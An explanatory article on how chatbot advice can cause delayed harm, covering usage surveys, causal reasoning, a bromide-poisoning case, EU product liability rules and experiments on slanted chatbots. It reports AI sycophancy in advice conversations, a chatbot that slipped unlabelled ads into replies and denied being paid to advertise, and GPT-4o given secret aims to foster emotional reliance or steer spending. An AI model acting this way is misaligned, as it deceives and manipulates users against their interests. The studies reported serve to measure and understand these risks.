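# Long-delayed harms from conversational AI: how a chatbot's influence on everyday decisions can surface later, and how to detect it

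## How a conversation can cause harm weeks or years later

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for information and office work, and also to decide what to eat, whether to see a doctor, or whether to leave a job or a partner. Some then act on the answers. A long-delayed harm is damage to a person that appears well after the conversation that helped cause it, and the time in between is the lag.

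The evidence for such harms is uneven. Experiments have shown that people follow chatbot advice and that some of the resulting changes last for weeks. Doctors have described at least one injury, in which a man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT a question about diet and developed poisoning about three months later. The claim that conversations cause serious harm to many people months or years later is an inference from facts like these.

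### How many people ask

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them use chatbots. One adult in five gets medical advice from a chatbot, one in five gets diet and fitness information, and one in ten goes to one for emotional support or advice. Among chatbot users, the shares are 42%, 40% and 20%. Pew's accompanying breakdown by age, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, shows that 30% of adults under 30 ask about diet and fitness, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. For emotional support, the shares are 20% and 2%. The people who ask most therefore also have the most years ahead in which a slow effect could appear.

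Counting conversations rather than people gives a smaller number. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, leaving about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of those, users asked what they personally should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% excludes people who wanted only general information, even if they meant to act on it.

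In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) put the share of users who regularly ask AI for personal advice at up to 20%. In their own trial for the UK AI Security Institute, about 75% of participants who discussed a personal problem later reported following the advice.

### From answer to outcome

A chatbot's answer can lead to harm through a series of steps. The answer changes what the user believes or plans, the user makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made, and that decision leads to an outcome such as a debt, an illness or a lost friendship. Every step has to occur, so a bad answer harms nobody if the user ignores it or never carries out the resulting plan.

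The delay can occur at any of these links, and where it occurs affects what a researcher would have to look for. Three invented cases illustrate this.

**The damage builds slowly after the decision.** A 35-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether it makes sense to stop paying into her workplace pension for two years to have more cash. The chatbot says it does, and she opts out the same evening. She and her employer would together have paid in £200 a month. After two years her pension pot is £4,800 smaller than it would have been, and if that money would have grown at 5% a year, the gap is about £20,700 when she is 67.

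**A false belief may do no harm until a decision depends on it.** A man asks a chatbot in passing whether home insurance covers flooding. It replies that it normally does, which is wrong for the policies sold where he lives. He doesn't own a house, so he does nothing with the answer. Two years later he buys one near a river, remembers the answer and turns down separate flood cover. The river floods the following year. A follow-up study six months after the conversation would have found no effect on his finances, because he had not yet made a decision based on the false belief.

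**Small influences add up.** Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about each quarrel with her difficult brother. The chatbot always replies with sympathy and treats her side as a little more reasonable than his. After forty exchanges, she stops speaking to him. No single reply caused the break, and she could not say which mattered most.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a similar case in which someone keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. They present it as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants generally behave this way. Their comparison with social media adds feedback to the idea of accumulation. What a person looks for next depends partly on what they have already seen, so the fortieth question may itself be a product of the first thirty-nine answers. Order also matters, because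 a request can be more persuasive once trust has developed.

### What counts as an effect

To say that a conversation harmed someone is to compare two lives. Write Y_t for some outcome at time t after the conversation, such as savings in pounds or a score on a depression questionnaire. Let Y_t(1) be its value if the person has the conversation, and Y_t(0) its value if the same person does not. The effect on that person at time t is the difference between the two, and the effect across a population is the average of those differences:

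E[Y_t(1) - Y_t(0)]

where E stands for the average. The subscript is there because one conversation can have quite different effects at different times. In the pension case the effect on the pot is minus £4,800 at two years and about minus £20,700 at thirty-two. In the flood case the effect on the man's finances is nil for two years, then slightly positive while he saves on premiums, and then very large and negative. A study that measures once, at a date that suits the researchers, gets one point on that curve.

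Y_t(0) is the counterfactual outcome, or what would have happened to the same person without the conversation. Nobody can observe it for someone who had the conversation, even with better records. A complete transcript and thirty years of the woman's bank statements would give Y_t(1), her actual outcome, to the penny, but they would not show Y_t(0).

Measuring harm also requires choosing a baseline, which could be no advice at all, a more careful answer from the same chatbot, a web search or a talk with a friend. This choice can determine whether a conversation looks harmful or helpful. Some users in Anthropic's sample told Claude they were asking it because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, the realistic alternative to a mediocre answer may have been no answer. The company's researchers acknowledge that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or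 whom people would have asked instead.

Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without a conversation, so they compare groups. In a randomised trial, they assign people by chance either to have the conversation or not to have it. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in temperament, income and everything else, so the second group's outcomes provide an estimate of what would have happened to the first group without the conversation. Researchers can then attribute a later difference between the groups to the conversation.

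Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who did not is much less safe. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) covers a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had at some point used a chatbot for mental health support. Among recent users, those who had turned to one within the previous month, depressive symptoms at a clinical level were 2.2 times as likely as among the rest. Perhaps the chatbots made some of them worse. But people who feel bad are also the ones who look for help, and that alone could produce the figure. Loneliness might drive both the symptoms and the chatbot use. A link that arises because some third factor drives both is called confounding. In the notation above, the raw gap between users and non-users is the sum of two quantities:

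(effect on the users) + (average Y_t(0) of users - average Y_t(0) of non-users)

The second quantity is the gap that would have existed if chatbots had never been invented. A survey taken at one point in time measures only the sum of the two.

Even a perfectly measured average can hide serious harm to a few people. If advice leaves 99 people £100 better off and one person £9,900 worse off, the average effect is zero. Li and colleagues warn about this and about the opposite mistake, since a researcher who searches enough subgroups for a harmed one will probably find one by chance.

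### Why scoring single answers misses it

Testers usually give a chatbot a question and have the reply scored by a person or an autograder, which is a language model that classifies or scores conversations. The scorer can catch the flood answer because it contains a plain error of fact. The scorer will probably pass the pension answer, which might set out the pros and cons well and still lead a particular woman, whose finances the scorer doesn't know, to make a poor choice. The scorer will also pass all forty replies about the brother if it scores them one at a time.

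Li and colleagues call this blind spot trajectory neglect, by which they mean concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable reply in a sample of its outputs. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which calls for the field to measure changes in users over long periods, gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts. A mention in one session may mean little, but the same remark at the end of a worsening series means something else, and a tester who sees only the last session cannot tell the two apart.

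Training can introduce the same short-term focus. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. Ratings made minutes after an answer can reward clarity, warmth and apparent good sense, but not a good outcome three years later, because the rater doesn't yet know it. Users who judge an answer on the spot are in the same position. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. They may well be right, but when a condition develops slowly, they are judging how the answer read rather than how it affected their health.

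People tend to like answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit, for instance by declaring a partner to be in the wrong after hearing one side. Anthropic's autograder found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's view and 9% when they did not. Although Anthropic was measuring its own product with its own model as the judge, the results suggest that the slow estrangement from the brother is not far-fetched, since Claude was sycophantic more often than average in conversations about relationships.

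Anthropic then trained a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, partly on invented relationship scenarios, and reports that its sycophancy rate in relationship guidance is half that of the previous version. The company did not measure whether these better answers improved anyone's relationships.

### How time can undo an effect

Delay can hide harm or let it grow, but harm can also disappear over time as people forget what they read. The persistence of an effect is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. If an answer moves someone's opinion by 10 points on a scale and 4 points remain a month later, the persistence is 40%.

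Forgetting a chatbot's answer protects people more when the delay comes before they act on it than when it comes after. If the man had forgotten the flood answer before he bought his house, he might have read the policy. Forgetting doesn't help the woman with the pension, because her decision stays in force after she has forgotten the reasons for it, and she has to remember to opt back in.

People also check the advice they get. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of those asking for guidance mentioned that they had looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is presumably higher, since not everyone who did so would mention it. According to HealthDay, the young adults who had recently used chatbots for mental health advice were 50% more likely than others to have asked friends and 63% more likely to have turned to family, but no more likely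 to have seen a mental health professional. A later reply from the chatbot may also correct an earlier one, and people reverse decisions they regret. If the woman rejoins her pension after six months, she has missed £1,200 of contributions instead of £4,800. But she can only do that if she notices the problem, and a 35-year-old is unlikely to notice that her pension is slightly too small. Other decisions, such as selling a house or skipping a test for a disease that was still treatable, are much harder to reverse.

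A lasting change can also be good. Advice is supposed to change what people do, and sleeping better a year after a conversation about sleep is a long-delayed effect too.

### Rare effects among a billion users

Suppose that one user in 1,000 gets a seriously flawed answer to a question that matters, that four in five of those believe it, that three in four of the believers act on it, and that one in 60 of those who act comes to serious harm that he or she would otherwise have escaped. Multiplying along the chain gives

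0.001 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1/60 = 0.00001

or one harmed user in 100,000. Every number in that line is invented. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could be far lower or far higher.

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives more than 1.2 billion weekly users. At the hypothetical rate of one in 100,000, that makes 12,000 people. If only the fifth of users who may regularly seek personal advice are at risk, the count falls to 2,400 out of 240 million. If the rate applies to a week of use rather than a lifetime of it, 12,000 people a week would be over 600,000 a year. These figures cover only ChatGPT. Google reports a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in the autumn of 2025, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes, though monthly and weekly counts are not directly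 comparable and many people must appear in more than one of them.

A rare benefit at this scale would also reach thousands of people. The harms are hard to find because 12,000 people spread over the world, with debts, illnesses and family rifts that look like everyone else's, would not stand out in any hospital's or bank's records. Most of them would have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

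## A poisoning three months after a diet question, and how its cause could be proved

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department in Seattle because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, told the doctors he took no medicines or supplements, and seemed normal when they examined him. For three months he had been using sodium bromide instead of table salt, a swap he made after consulting ChatGPT. He did not mention this until his treatment had begun to work.

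Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) described the poisoning in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases. Their evidence that bromide poisoned the man is about as good as a single case can offer, but they have much weaker evidence that ChatGPT led him to take it. A court would need evidence of both.

### How the doctors found the bromide

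The first clue was a chloride reading of 126 mmol/L, when the normal range is 98 to 108. This was odd because the man's sodium was normal. His anion gap, the main positive ions in the blood minus the main negative ones, was minus 21 instead of above zero as normal. A strongly negative gap suggests that the laboratory's machine is counting something else as chloride, and the common type of electrode that the hospital used counts bromide this way. After consulting poison control and ruling out salicylates (the aspirin family) and high blood fats, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause.

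Meanwhile, the man was getting worse, and within 24 hours he was hearing and seeing things that were not there. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water he was offered. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, electrolytes and the antipsychotic risperidone.

As he improved, he told them that he had recently noticed acne, tiredness, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and thirst. He also said he had read that sodium chloride was bad for him, could find advice only on cutting sodium, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride instead. He had studied nutrition at college. He bought the sodium bromide online.

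A dedicated test measured his bromide at 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3 mg/L). He spent three weeks in hospital, came off risperidone before he left, and was still stable two weeks later. The diagnosis is more convincing because the doctors suspected bromism from his blood chemistry before they heard about the swap.

### Why it took months

Bromide leaves the body slowly. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, gives its half-life in humans as 285 hours, plus or minus 34. This means the body takes just under 12 days to clear half the bromide it holds. The gut absorbs nearly all the bromide a person swallows.

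Suppose someone takes the same dose D every day. With a 12-day half-life, the load in the body after t days is

load = D × (12 / ln 2) × (1 - 2^(-t/12))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The middle term comes to 17.3 and the last bracket climbs from zero towards one, so the load rises towards 17.3 daily doses. At that point the body clears as much each day as the person takes in. The load gets halfway there in 12 days and 97% of the way in 60.

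That half-life is probably too short for this man, who had deliberately removed chloride from his food. The kidneys clear bromide along with chloride and retain more bromide when chloride is scarce, which is why doctors treat bromism with salt water. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy*, an abstract from 1902, reports that epilepsy patients on a low-salt diet needed only half the usual dose of bromide. *Bromide toxicosis (bromism) secondary to a decreased chloride intake after dietary transition* describes an epileptic dog on potassium bromide that became ill after a new diet supplied less chloride. Nobody measured how fast the man cleared bromide, but if its half-life in his body was twice the usual figure, it would have kept building up for longer.

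| Days of constant dosing | Load with a 12-day half-life (in daily doses) | Load with a 24-day half-life (in daily doses) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| 24 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| 60 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| 90 | 17.2 | 32.0 |

If the 12-day figure is right, almost nothing more accumulates in the third month. Accumulation alone therefore explains a lag of several weeks better than a lag of three months. Slower clearance could account for the rest, and so could the time people put up with acne and bad sleep before seeing a doctor.

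The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of his dose. Bromide spreads mostly through the fluid outside the cells, and a 70-kilogram man has perhaps 15 to 20 litres of it. At 1,700 mg/L, his body would hold 25 to 34 grams of bromide, and dividing by 17.3 gives a dose of 1.5 to 2 grams a day. That is less than half a teaspoon of sodium bromide, a believable amount for someone salting his food with it. If his kidneys cleared bromide slowly, the true dose was lower. He would have had no warning from any single meal. A week after the change, he would have been carrying about a third of the eventual load and may well have felt fine.

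### Separating the bromide from the answer

Lawyers distinguish general causation (whether an exposure can cause a given harm) from specific causation (whether it did so in a particular person). The case contains two causal links, and each needs both kinds of proof.

Bromide has long been known to cause psychosis, which establishes general causation. Eichenberger and colleagues note that bromism may have contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. Bennekou and colleagues describe volunteer studies in which women who took 9 mg of bromide per kilogram of body weight daily for 12 weeks showed measurable changes in brain activity. In one of these studies, some thyroid hormones also rose but stayed within the normal range. By the estimate above, the man took two to three times that dose for about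 the same length of time.

The evidence for specific causation is nearly as strong, though it has gaps. The man ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet and was deficient in vitamins C, B12 and folate, and B12 deficiency can cause psychiatric symptoms. He was also given both fluids and an antipsychotic, so his recovery doesn't by itself show that bromide was the cause. Still, a bromide level 230 times the upper limit, together with skin problems, unsteadiness and thirst, is hard to attribute to anything other than bromide poisoning.

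The link between ChatGPT and the bromide is the first one that is hard to prove. Eichenberger and colleagues tested general causation by asking ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. So at least one version could produce roughly the kind of answer that might have led the patient to bromide.

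They could not establish what the man had read because they never had access to his conversation. They inferred from the timeline that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Answers also differ between runs and depend on what the user has typed before. Rerunning the question a hundred times on the right model would show how often bromide comes up, but it would not recover the messages that came before his question.

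The published facts fit very different conversations. The man might have asked what to put on his food instead of table salt and been given bromide without a warning. Or he could have asked a chemistry question, received a correct answer about cleaning products, and applied it to his diet himself. The doctors thought the exchange was probably about some use other than eating, such as cleaning. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested he swap table salt for bromide, which is more than the medical report supports.

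The man might have found bromide with a search engine alone. He had decided to cut out chloride before the chatbot answered him, and he was already searching the literature for a way to do it. The idea of using bromide as table salt is also old. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommends it for epilepsy patients partly because it tastes so much like common salt that they can have it on bread, butter and eggs. The chatbot looks worse if we compare its answer with a better one instead of no answer. If it had asked what the chloride was for, and then told him that bromide is poisonous in quantity, it would quite possibly have stopped him.

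A few records would help narrow down the cause: the transcript, its date, the model version, and the date he ordered the sodium bromide. If he placed the order before the conversation, the case against ChatGPT would be very weak. This evidence gets harder to find as the delay grows. A chat history probably still exists after three months, but after ten years the user may have closed the account and the company may have deleted its copy. Developers can run bulk searches of the conversations they hold, but they seldom know what happened to the user afterwards, and the doctor who sees the outcome seldom has the conversation.

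### When there is no blood test

Bromide leaves a trace in the blood. A debt, a depression or a divorce has many possible causes and no equivalent test, so a claimant may have to argue from what happens to groups of people. The usual tool is the probability of causation. Let RR be the relative risk, which is the risk of the outcome among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. Then

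probability of causation = (RR - 1) / RR

Suppose that 10 in 1,000 unexposed people develop a condition and 15 in 1,000 exposed people do. The relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 15 exposed cases, 10 would have happened anyway and 5 are extra, so a randomly chosen exposed case has a 5/15, or 33%, chance of being one of the extra ones. At an RR of 2 the chance is 50%, and at 3 it is 67%. English and American civil courts generally require a claimant to show that the cause was more likely than not, which is why American judges have sometimes looked for an RR above 2. A court that wanted 90% certainty would need an RR of 10.

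The formula's result is only as reliable as the RR used. A survey of young adults covered by HealthDay found a ratio of 2.2 for depressive symptoms. With that ratio, the formula gives 55%, which would make a chatbot the probable cause of every recent user's symptoms. If confounding explains the entire association, the correct figure is zero.

Good data from a randomised trial would remove that problem but leave others. One is that chatbot advice may help some people and harm others with the same condition. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 would fall seriously ill without the advice. The advice prevents 6 of those illnesses by sending people to a doctor early, but causes 6 new ones by falsely reassuring others. There are 10 cases with or without the advice, so RR is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the advice caused 6 of the 10 cases that occurred.

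Timing causes a similar error. If an exposure makes people ill at 60 who would otherwise have fallen ill at 70, a study that counts cases up to age 80 will have the same number in both groups. The formula again gives zero, even though each of them lost ten healthy years. This is a serious weakness for studying long-delayed harms, because much of an influence's effect may be to make harm happen sooner.

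The result depends heavily on how one defines the exposure. Suppose a certain kind of bad answer triples the risk of an injury, and one user in 1,000 gets such an answer. Across all users, RR is about 1.002, and the probability of causation for an injured user is 0.2%. For an injured user whose transcript shows that he received the bad answer, it is 67%. In the bromide case, the formula works well for the link between bromide and the illness, because bromism is rare among people who don't take bromide. The harder link to prove is the conversation's influence, and nobody has estimated a relative risk for that.

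### Whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, rewrote the rules for cases in which a product injures someone and the proof is hard to get. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

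The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries say "after 9 December", the wording before a correction in May 2026. The man in Seattle could not have used the directive, but someone in Europe who was poisoned in the same way after consulting a chatbot launched in 2027 might try to.

The European Union treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. But the recital that covers this (a numbered explanation in the preamble, which guides judges without binding them like an article) excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. The German government's explanatory memorandum to its bill repeats the exclusion. A chatbot is clearly software, but its answer looks a lot like information.

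In 2021 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided a case about bad health advice under the older 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper had printed a remedy that involved leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader followed it and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the physical paper. A chatbot company would certainly cite this ruling.

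*Unsettled Law* (2024) describes a similar reluctance in American courts, where judges have in effect considered whether a book was readable, not whether it was accurate. The article also questions how well the comparison with books applies to a model, because a book is written for everyone, while a model draws on what the individual user has told it and may tell that user what they want to hear.

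A claimant would probably do best to argue that the software was defective, rather than that its sentence about bromide was wrong. The claimant would say that a chatbot that offers a toxic substance as a substitute for table salt, without asking what it is for, lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The European Union's directive requires courts to take account of reasonably foreseeable use, which clearly includes asking a chatbot about food. Its recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The opposing argument is that the harm still came entirely from what the words meant, and that treating bad information as bad design would leave the exclusion of content with no effect. No provision settles the question, and no court has yet ruled on it under the new rules. The design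 argument seems stronger for a pattern, such as a model that regularly fails to warn about poisons, than for one wrong fact. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a similarly cautious view of therapeutic chatbots, suggesting that the directive may let some people harmed by manipulation sue the manufacturer.

Even a generous court could award compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of private data. Pure economic loss does not count, which rules out the woman who stopped paying into her pension. The man who turned down flood cover has a damaged house, but the river damaged it, and the chatbot cost him an insurance payout. The woman who broke with her brother would need a medically recognised illness. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* explains that a language model's bad career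 tip is also outside product liability. Most of the personal guidance that people seek on careers, money and relationships is therefore not covered, but a good deal of health advice might be.

People with purely financial losses have to rely on contract law or national negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

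When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions and that users should not rely on the output as a sole source of information. Under European Union rules, those terms would not defeat a claim, because a company cannot exclude liability for a defective product by contract, and warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A court may, however, reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. The defence would have substantial grounds for arguing this, because the man bought an industrial chemical online and ate it for three months as an experiment.

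### How the directive shifts the burden of proof

Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. For a chatbot, this could include the stored conversation, the model version and the company's safety tests. Under the European Union's recital 42, it can also include documents that the company has to compile from its records. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The company can request evidence too, and would presumably want the claimant's chat history and shopping receipts.

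Claimants can also benefit from presumptions, which the European Union's text sets out in Article 10. The defendant may rebut any of them.

- A company that fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose faces a presumption that its product was defective.
- If the claimant has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
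- If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly for technical or scientific reasons, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The last of these could matter a great deal because national courts often require a high degree of probability, which would defeat many legitimate claims, according to recital 48. Its examples of complexity include a link between a food product and the onset of a health condition, and a link that the claimant could otherwise prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A relative risk of 3, which implies a 67% probability that the exposure caused the harm, might fall short of a demanding national standard but be enough to show that causation is "likely".

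The bromide case lacks a transcript, though its chemistry is simple and nobody needs to examine the model's internals. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it has. If the user deleted the conversation, or the company did so under its normal retention policy, a claimant would struggle to invoke the presumption against companies that withhold evidence. Another presumption covers products that lack legally required logging, but it helps only if some law requires the conversation to be logged. The claimant could argue that the lost record makes proof excessively difficult, since the text mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular" and so leaves room for other reasons. He would still have to show that the chatbot's answer was a likely cause. The only evidence might be his own recollection, which he gave shortly after being psychotic.

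The practical effect will differ between countries, because each member state has to put the directive into its own national law by 9 December 2026. In autumn 2026, the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 states as under way and 13 as having made no significant progress (*Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which should make the presumption easier to obtain.

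Germany has since transposed the directive as well. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German act was published on 27 October 2026 and that courts there may also order third parties to disclose evidence. That would help someone harmed by a health app built on another company's model, because the model's supplier might hold the only surviving log. In Ireland, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the government had not published a draft law by 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

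In the United Kingdom the old rules remain in force. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software and AI systems as products. The commission's final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### How long an injured person has

The European Union's rules set two time limits on claims. One is a three-year limitation period, which starts only when the injured person knows, or reasonably should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. Someone who has been ill for five years without suspecting the chatbot's advice may therefore still be in time to claim.

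The second time limit applies regardless of what anyone knows. The right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, whenever the conversation took place, unless the person has already begun proceedings. If a company launches a chatbot in January 2027 and a user follows its bad advice in January 2034, the user has only three years left to begin proceedings, even if no harm has appeared yet.

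For latent injuries, the cut-off moves to 25 years if the injury emerged too slowly for the person to sue within ten. In the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the condition is that symptoms are slow to emerge according to medical evidence. This would cover an illness that builds up in the body for 15 years after someone follows bad dietary advice, but probably not an injury caused by a false belief that sat unused for 15 years. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in 2027 that two medicines are safe together, and she first takes them together in 2039 and collapses the same evening. Although the harm came 12 years after the advice, on the plain wording she is too late to sue, because the injury appeared within hours of the cause a doctor would identify and so was not latent.

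It may also be hard to say when the ten years began, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. An update restarts the ten-year period only if it is a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no other test, this means that the update changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also alters or increases the hazard. A replacement model might qualify, but a small adjustment to the chatbot's tone probably would not. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* points out that the same test can bring an older product under the new directive. The claimant therefore needs to know which version gave the answer, which the doctors in Seattle could not determine even for a conversation a few months old.

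American law has no single equivalent. Most states apply some form of discovery rule, under which time runs from when the claimant discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the injury and, in many states, its likely cause. The period is commonly two or three years. Time can start to run before the claimant knows that anyone was to blame. In United States v. Kubrick (1979), a case about claims against the federal government, the Supreme Court held that time ran once a patient knew of his injury and its cause, even though he did not yet know that the treatment had been negligent. The European three-year period is more favorable to claimants on this point, since it does not start until the person could know of the defect. Some American states also have a fixed cut-off like the European ten years, and others have none, so a very late claim could survive in one state and fail in another.

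## Sponsored and slanted answers that users do not notice

The man in Seattle remembered asking ChatGPT about chloride, which gave his doctors a starting point. Someone whose answer favoured a sponsor's product may remember the conversation just as well but not know the answer was slanted, and so could not tell a doctor, lawyer or researcher about that influence years later. Researchers have built slanted chatbots and writing tools to study how people respond when nobody tells them about the slant.

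### A chatbot that worked products into its answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that placed ads in its replies. Their software guessed the topic of each question, picked a matching product from a list, and prompted the language model to mention it subtly where relevant. It also kept a running profile of the user, guessing age, occupation and personality from the chat. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise routine might get one built around MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app.

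An early version of *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) describes the trial in detail. The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States, told them the study was about the chatbot's personality, and kept data from the 179 who completed it properly. They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one that put a small blue "Sponsored" link under each reply containing an ad. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, making six groups of 28 to 31 people. Everyone did three set tasks, such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then a task of their own and three minutes of free use. Products came up about eight times per conversation.

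In the four advertising groups, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions," and another assumed that the chatbot had mentioned LinkedIn and Coursera because they were popular and trustworthy. When the researchers asked all participants whether they could spot a chatbot's ads, 35% thought they could, 35% thought they could not, and the rest said it would depend. These answers are self-assessments, so they don't measure how often participants actually detect ads.

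Participants who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o gave the highest ratings of any group for helpfulness, credibility, relevance and convincingness, and felt the most positive about the products. Some participants mistook the product links for references, which may partly explain the credibility scores. However, an autograder scored the advertising system below the plain one in every category on a standard set of tasks, although that test used a smaller model.

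The groups were too small to settle whether people prefer answers with ads in them. If ratings on the seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, two groups of 30 must differ by about 0.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The safer conclusion is that frequent, well-written ads did not put people off. Clumsier ads did, since participants felt most negative about the products when GPT-3.5 promoted them without a label.

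Across all six groups, 21 people said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, mostly about diet, exercise and health. That count includes people who saw no ads, so it is evidence that people follow chatbots' suggestions but not that the advertising worked. In the advertising groups, 27 of the 119 people asked the chatbot about a product it had promoted, which is better evidence of an effect, but nobody checked what they bought afterwards.

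### What the "Sponsored" label changed

Most people saw the products, and about half of those who got the label noticed it. Very few clicked on it. The early version of the paper gives the number as three in one place and four in another, and a later presentation by Tang and colleagues gives it as two. *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, an Inside Retail article by two of the researchers, reports that half of the people who got the label did not notice "advertising language". This refers to the label, though a reader could easily take it to mean the products.

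Participants who got labelled ads from GPT-4o gave it lower scores on the questionnaire as a whole than those who got the same ads unlabelled, and labels also made people less inclined to adopt the suggestions. If the label affected only the half who saw it, its effect on them was about twice the average effect. Even so, the labelled GPT-4o group rated the chatbot more helpful and credible than the group without ads did.

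More people typed objections into the chat than clicked on the link. About 18 participants asked about the ads, and many told the chatbot to stop. GPT-4o mostly did, but GPT-3.5 had trouble doing so. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise, so users can't rely on asking it directly.

Commercial chatbots can show ads without changing their answers, unlike the chatbot in the experiment. Inside Retail reports that OpenAI is rolling out ads in ChatGPT but has said it will not let them alter the replies. The experiment also put an ad in every reply that was even remotely relevant to the product. A company that inserted an ad only once a week would annoy its users less, and they would probably find the ads harder to spot.

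### Hidden aims in everyday advice

A company might also want its users to come back more often, hand over personal data or adopt certain views. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested aims like these in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, using a framework they call PUPPET. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each chose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

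In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had secret instructions. The harmful instructions were, for example, to encourage emotional reliance, make overwork seem normal, or steer people towards spending. The prosocial instructions were to do the reverse, such as by pointing out cheaper alternatives. In the other two groups, GPT-4o had no hidden aim. For each kind of instruction, one version used the participant's background and personality and the other did not.

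Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement connected to the hidden aim. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first, with the sign set so that a positive number means movement towards the aim.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Average shift without personal details | Average shift with personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 9.7 | 10.4 |
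| Prosocial hidden aim | -2.8 | -0.4 |
| No hidden aim | 3.5 | -0.5 |

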